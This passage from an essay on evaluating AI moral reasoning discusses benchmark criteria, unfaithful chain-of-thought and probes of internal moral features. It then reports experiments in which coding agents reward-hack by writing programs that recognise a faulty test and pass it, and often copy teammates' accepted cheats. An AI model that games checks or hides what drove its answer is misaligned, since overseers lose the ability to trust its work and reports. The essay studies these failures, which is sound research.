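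Looser criteria will raise almost anyone's score, so the increase alone does not show that the models reason well. It matters more whether the original criteria were unfair, and the philosophers' own instructions somewhat support the view that many were. However, the revised benchmark hardly separates good models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on it, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either small models are already good at moral analysis, or the revised criteria mostly test whether an answer mentions the usual considerations, which a long list can do without weighing any of them.

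Language models also proposed the new criteria, reviewed them and marked the answers. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares this kind of arrangement to students marking each other's homework, because a model can judge moral sensitivity only if it already has some. It proposes checking instead whether a model keeps picking out the same features when a tester changes something that should not matter. This test does not need a marker with good moral judgement, but a model could pass it by consistently picking out the wrong features.

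Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons. Both sets of criteria apply to what a model has written. The largest model in several families did not score highest on MoReBench, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that large models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, the written text leaves out some of the reasoning, even if everything in it is true.

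### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments that cast doubt on whether this reasoning shows why the model answered as it did. In some of these experiments, Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) put a hint about the answer into a question and found that models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

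To apply the method to a moral question, an experimenter could ask a model whether a nurse may read a colleague's medical file, then ask again, adding that a well-known professor thinks the nurse may. The model might answer no the first time and yes the second, with its reasoning for the second answer discussing only the colleague's safety. If this happens reliably, the professor's opinion changed the answer, and someone who read only the reasoning would not be able to tell.

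The model resembles Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who never mentioned the position of the stockings as a reason for their choice. Critics defended the shoppers by separating the cause of an answer from the deliberation behind it. The same defence could be made for the model, but it would not show that the model is morally competent, because moral competence requires the answer to depend on the relevant considerations, whether or not the text describes them well.

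Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, conclude from earlier studies that a model's written reasoning often differs from the hidden computation that produces its answer. They would still use written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but would not accept it as an explanation without further checks. It may be more misleading in moral matters, where readers easily mistake good prose for good judgement. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests that models appeal to different principles but all write in the same elevated register, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg associated with the most advanced stage of moral development. On this view, the register may be a product of training that reveals little about the reasons behind an answer.

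*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites studies from 2025 in which a model's written reasoning tended to be faithful to how it reached the answer when the model needed that reasoning to do the task. A model may need to write down intermediate steps to compare five patients' waiting times, blood groups and chances of survival correctly, but it needs none to condemn a robbery. A 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Written reasoning is therefore probably least informative on easy moral questions, where it is also most persuasive.

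An experimenter can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering a step and letting the model continue from there. If the text says that the patient refused treatment, and changing "refused" to "accepted" leaves the conclusion as it was, then the conclusion probably did not depend on that step. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper among the 69 they examined that had tested whether a model's justifications were the basis for its verdicts. MoReBench does not test this either. Chiu and colleagues compared models' average scores for their reasoning with their scores for their final answers and found a correlation of 0.47 after correcting for length and 0.21 without the correction. Neither was statistically significant by the usual standard. Even a high correlation would have shown only that models with better written reasoning also tend to give better answers.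 For some commercial models, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning.

Researchers can also examine a language model's internal activity rather than its text. The model contains no list of norms like the one Arnold and Scheutz wanted to inspect, but researchers can record its activity while it processes a sentence and look for parts that respond to moral differences. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes such a search in 14 models. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" and "Lying to save your public face is morally", and examines which components react to the difference.

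A component that reacts to this pair might be responding to the moral difference, to a difference in what people approve of more generally, or just to the words "innocent lives". The study therefore adds pairs about etiquette, prudence, taste and good reasoning, and neutral pairs about topics such as the weather in Paris. It also tests the components on new pairs, because components chosen for reacting strongly to one set of sentences will look better on that set than they are. The logic is the same as with the surprise party, but the experimenter now observes part of the process as well as the answer. Even if a component represents moral differences, the model may not use it when deciding what to do.

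### What a solitary test can miss

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which limits what its good answers can show, as with the suspicious clerk. But even if a model never recognised a test, anyone who had studied it only in isolation could still misjudge it.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in November 2026 on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Reward hacking means earning a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Each agent had to write a program and could run it against a set of tests. One test was faulty, and every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to try to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the problem, while a dishonest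 one could write a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put such agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier programs, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups used the same model and had the same rule against cheating.

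The instructions also affected how often agents cheated. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. So even when an agent is tested alone, the results can be very different because of one line that isn't about whether cheating is allowed.

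One explanation is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. Someone might defend them on this basis, as they might defend the market trader whose buyers all know the custom. Acceptance seems to matter, since copying fell from 96% to 68% with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. But most of the agents still copied it, and a penalty is hard to mistake for permission. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid's other explanation is that agents find in the record a method that works. Agents copied a cheat 72 times out of 84 even when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, which suggests that imitating others doesn't fully explain the copying.

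Vaid also tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe, a simple statistical tool that detects a pattern in a model's internal activity. This probe detected the pattern that appeared when the instructions permitted cheating. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), the activity scored 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and a resemblance to permission does not show that the pattern caused the cheating. Still, this evidence does not rely on the agents' written reasoning, which often cited the acceptance as a reason to copy.

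A solitary test measures how often an agent cheats when it works alone, but how often it will cheat at work depends on what it encounters there. Suppose an agent sees an accepted cheat in one task out of ten. At the rates in Vaid's teams, it would cheat in 0.1 × 94% + 0.9 × 4% = 13% of its tasks. If it saw one in half of its tasks, it would cheat in 49% of them, but the solitary test gives 7% in both cases.

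Such a test can also rank two models in the wrong order. With no accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 17%, so gpt-4.1 looked slightly more honest, though the difference may not be real. After one accepted cheat, the rates rose to 86% and 58%. An employer who chose gpt-4.1 for its lower initial rate would have picked the model more likely to copy a dishonest colleague.

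These agents, like the seminarians who hurried past the man in the doorway, give an observer reason to ask what they do in a particular situation before calling them honest or dishonest in general. The model's internal settings stayed fixed throughout, so the agents' behaviour did not come from any lasting change in the model. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

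Vaid recommends that testers let agents see other agents' marked work. This would have revealed the difference between gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.6-terra. It did reveal that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That is much better evidence of honesty than never cheating alone, though every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid cites another 2026 study, with a different set-up, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.
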